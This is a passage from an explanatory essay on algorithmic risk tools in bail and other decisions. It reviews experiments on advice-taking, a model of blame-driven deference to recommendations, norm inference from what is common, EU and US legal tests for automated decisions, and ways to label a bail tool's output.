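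No real patient was at risk, and a clinician in a real emergency might rely on the software more or less than these participants did. The summaries also stated the man's race, which may have made participants more careful to avoid bias, so the lack of bias among those who decided alone may not hold in practice.

A flag also reflects values. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on decision support, argues that software which only describes a case can still favour certain goals. In this experiment, someone had to choose to flag the risk of violence rather than, say, the risk that the man would harm himself. Someone also had to choose how likely violence must be before the flag appears, like the threshold in the bail example.

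### Advice from a machine that errs like a person

People also respond to the kinds of errors a machine makes. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) ran experiments with 901 participants on three tasks: guessing whether someone in a photo was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again. Participants answered, saw a program's answer, and could then change their own. In the first half, they also learned which answers had been right.

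The researchers built the programs by taking the correct answers and changing some of them to wrong ones. The programs in each comparison were equally accurate, but some erred on cases that most people get wrong and others on cases that most people get right.

Participants rated the programs with humanlike errors as more useful, accurate and predictable than the programs with unfamiliar errors, although they were no more accurate. Participants were also more likely to change their answer when a program with humanlike errors disagreed with them. But these programs disagreed with them less often, so the programs with unfamiliar errors had more influence overall.

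The two kinds of program differ greatly in how much they could help. Take a woman who is right in 60 of 100 cases, and two programs that are also right in 60. The first errs in the same 40 cases as she does, so it can't correct her or mislead her. The second is right in all 40 of the cases she gets wrong, but wrong in 40 of the ones she gets right. She could reach 100 correct answers if she followed its advice only when it was right, or fall to 20 if she followed it only when it was wrong. In the experiments, programs with unfamiliar errors, like the second, improved accuracy slightly more, but fell much further short of the improvement they made possible.

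The programs in this study were artificial, but a model trained on judges' rulings would tend to make humanlike errors, because it learns the systematic errors that the judges share. If judges react as these participants did, they will seldom notice such a model's mistakes and will find it reliable, perhaps only because it agrees with them.

### When overruling the software is costly

Suppose a judge releases a man whom software recommended detaining, and he then attacks someone. She will probably face more blame than if the software had recommended release. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this situation mathematically. In the model, a recommendation changes both what the judge believes about the man and how bad the consequences of a mistake would be for her.

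Let needless detention cost 1 and harm by a released man cost 4. If the judge releases a man against a recommendation to detain him and he does harm, she bears an extra personal cost of 5:

| | He would do harm | He would not |
|---|---|---|
| She releases him | 4, or 9 if the software recommended detention | 0 |
| She detains him | 0 | 1 |

The formula C/(C + H) from the bail example makes detention the better choice when the risk of harm is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. But after a recommendation to detain, harm counts as 9 for the judge instead of 4, so she will detain anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

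The judge might put a man's risk at 12% from the file and the hearing. The software then recommends detention, and she sensibly raises her estimate to 15%. By the court's costs, she should still release him, because release has an average cost of 0.60 (15% of 4) and detention 0.85 (85% of 1). By her own costs, release now has an average cost of 1.35, so she detains him. Without the software she would have released him, which would have been the better decision. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in some settings, any recommendation is worse than none for this reason, even though it gives the judge correct information.

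The same can happen in the other direction if a judge fears criticism for detaining someone the software recommended releasing. That fear may be weaker, since nobody finds out what a detained person would have done if released.

One remedy is to design the software to recommend detention less often than if it made the decision itself. Another is to make no recommendation in doubtful cases, where the software adds little and the judge's own knowledge matters most. Replacing recommendations with risk scores doesn't necessarily help, because a judge, or a newspaper after something goes wrong, may treat a high score as a recommendation to detain.

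The model shows what would happen if judges feared blame in this way, but it doesn't measure how much they do. The Dane County commissioners who rejected almost half of the cash bail recommendations evidently didn't fear it much. But McLaughlin and Spiess cite work by the economist Albright that finds recommendations affect how judges weigh risks.

Designers who know how people react to predictions could also change the numbers they show. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, imagine a loan manager who underestimates high probabilities. If the software estimates an 80% chance that an applicant will repay, he treats it as 67%. Software built to control his decision would show him 94%, which he would treat as 80%. That might lead to better loans, but the 94% would no longer be a prediction, and a manager who found out would have good reason to distrust every number the software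 showed him.

### From "most judges do" to "judges should"

A predicted ruling may also influence a judge because people tend to infer that common behaviour is right. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic in the Stability and Change of Moral Norms* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments that varied how common generous and selfish behaviour was. Participants judged both kinds of behaviour to be more moral and less deserving of punishment when they were common.

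Even children tend to think that people should do what their group does. In *So It Is, So It Shall Be* (2017), Roberts, Gelman and Ho told children about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless ways, such as which berries they ate. Children disapproved of a Hibble who ate the Glerks' berries, though less so as they got older. In *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?* (2016), Tworek and Cimpian suggest that people make this inference because they usually explain a custom by the merits of the thing itself and overlook explanations such as history or advertising. For instance, they may think that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, and so conclude that giving roses is good.

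In the bail example, the ruling model's "70% of judges would detain him" seems the most likely output to trigger this inference because, unlike a 20% risk of arrest, it describes what is common. The inference isn't always a mistake, since agreement among careful colleagues is some evidence that they are right. It is unclear how much of the effect carries over to judges who see a prediction, because the participants in these studies learned how other people behaved, not what a computer predicted, and they weren't judges who had to give reasons. Researchers could test this by showing judges the same case with different percentages and measuring whether they change only their ruling or also their view of what justice requires.

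### Where the law draws the line

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited how far a company that sells scores can defend itself by saying that it only predicts and its customer decides. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, SCHUFA replied that the lender had made the decision.

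Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. The court held that calculating the score counts as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender can't explain the score and the agency, which can, claims it didn't decide anything. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to use in contracts.

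The regulation doesn't apply to American bail hearings, but its test is still useful there. When commissioners in Dane County saw the recommendation, they departed from it in about a quarter of cases, so they seem to have made their own decisions. If judges in another county followed the tool 99% of the time, it would be much less convincing to call its output "only a score."

A similar question arises in American medical law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Exempt software may recommend a treatment, but the doctor must be able to review the basis for the recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify for the exemption.

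Under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2022 guidance on the statute, software that offers a doctor several options could qualify for the exemption, but software that gives a risk score for a specific disease could not. A prediction alone could therefore face stricter rules than a list of recommendations. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

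The European test depends on how heavily someone relies on the output, and the American test depends on whether she can check it. Neither depends only on whether the output is worded as a prediction or a recommendation.

### One output written three ways

A bail tool's output should therefore make clear which kind of statement it is and what it depends on. The three programs from the bail example could print the following for the same man:

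| | Predicted ruling | Predicted rearrest | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | "Judges in this county detained 70% of similar defendants." | "Police arrested 20% of similar defendants again before trial, among those whom judges released." | "Detain. His 20% risk of a new arrest is above the county's 10% limit." |
| Target to disclose | Whose rulings the model learned from, and from which years | Which arrests count, that many offences lead to none, and that the records contain no outcomes for detained people | Everything disclosed for the rearrest risk, plus the evidence that detention prevents new arrests |
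| Standard to disclose | None applied: the figure doesn't show whether the rulings were right | None applied: the figure doesn't show how much risk justifies jail | Who set the 10% limit, when and for what purpose, and which aims it leaves out |
| Costs to disclose | None weighed | None weighed, unless the tool adds a label such as "high risk", which needs a cut-off and a reason for it | One new arrest counts as ten times as bad as one detention |

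The Dane County printout contained versions of the last two columns. Its scores ran from 1 to 6, so a commissioner who saw a 5 would have needed to know what share of people with that score were arrested again. Its recommendation came from a framework that included the county's values, which she would have needed to see to know whether she shared them.

If a judge can see how the recommendation weighs a new arrest against a detention and thinks the arrest is only four times as bad, she can reject the recommendation without disputing the prediction.
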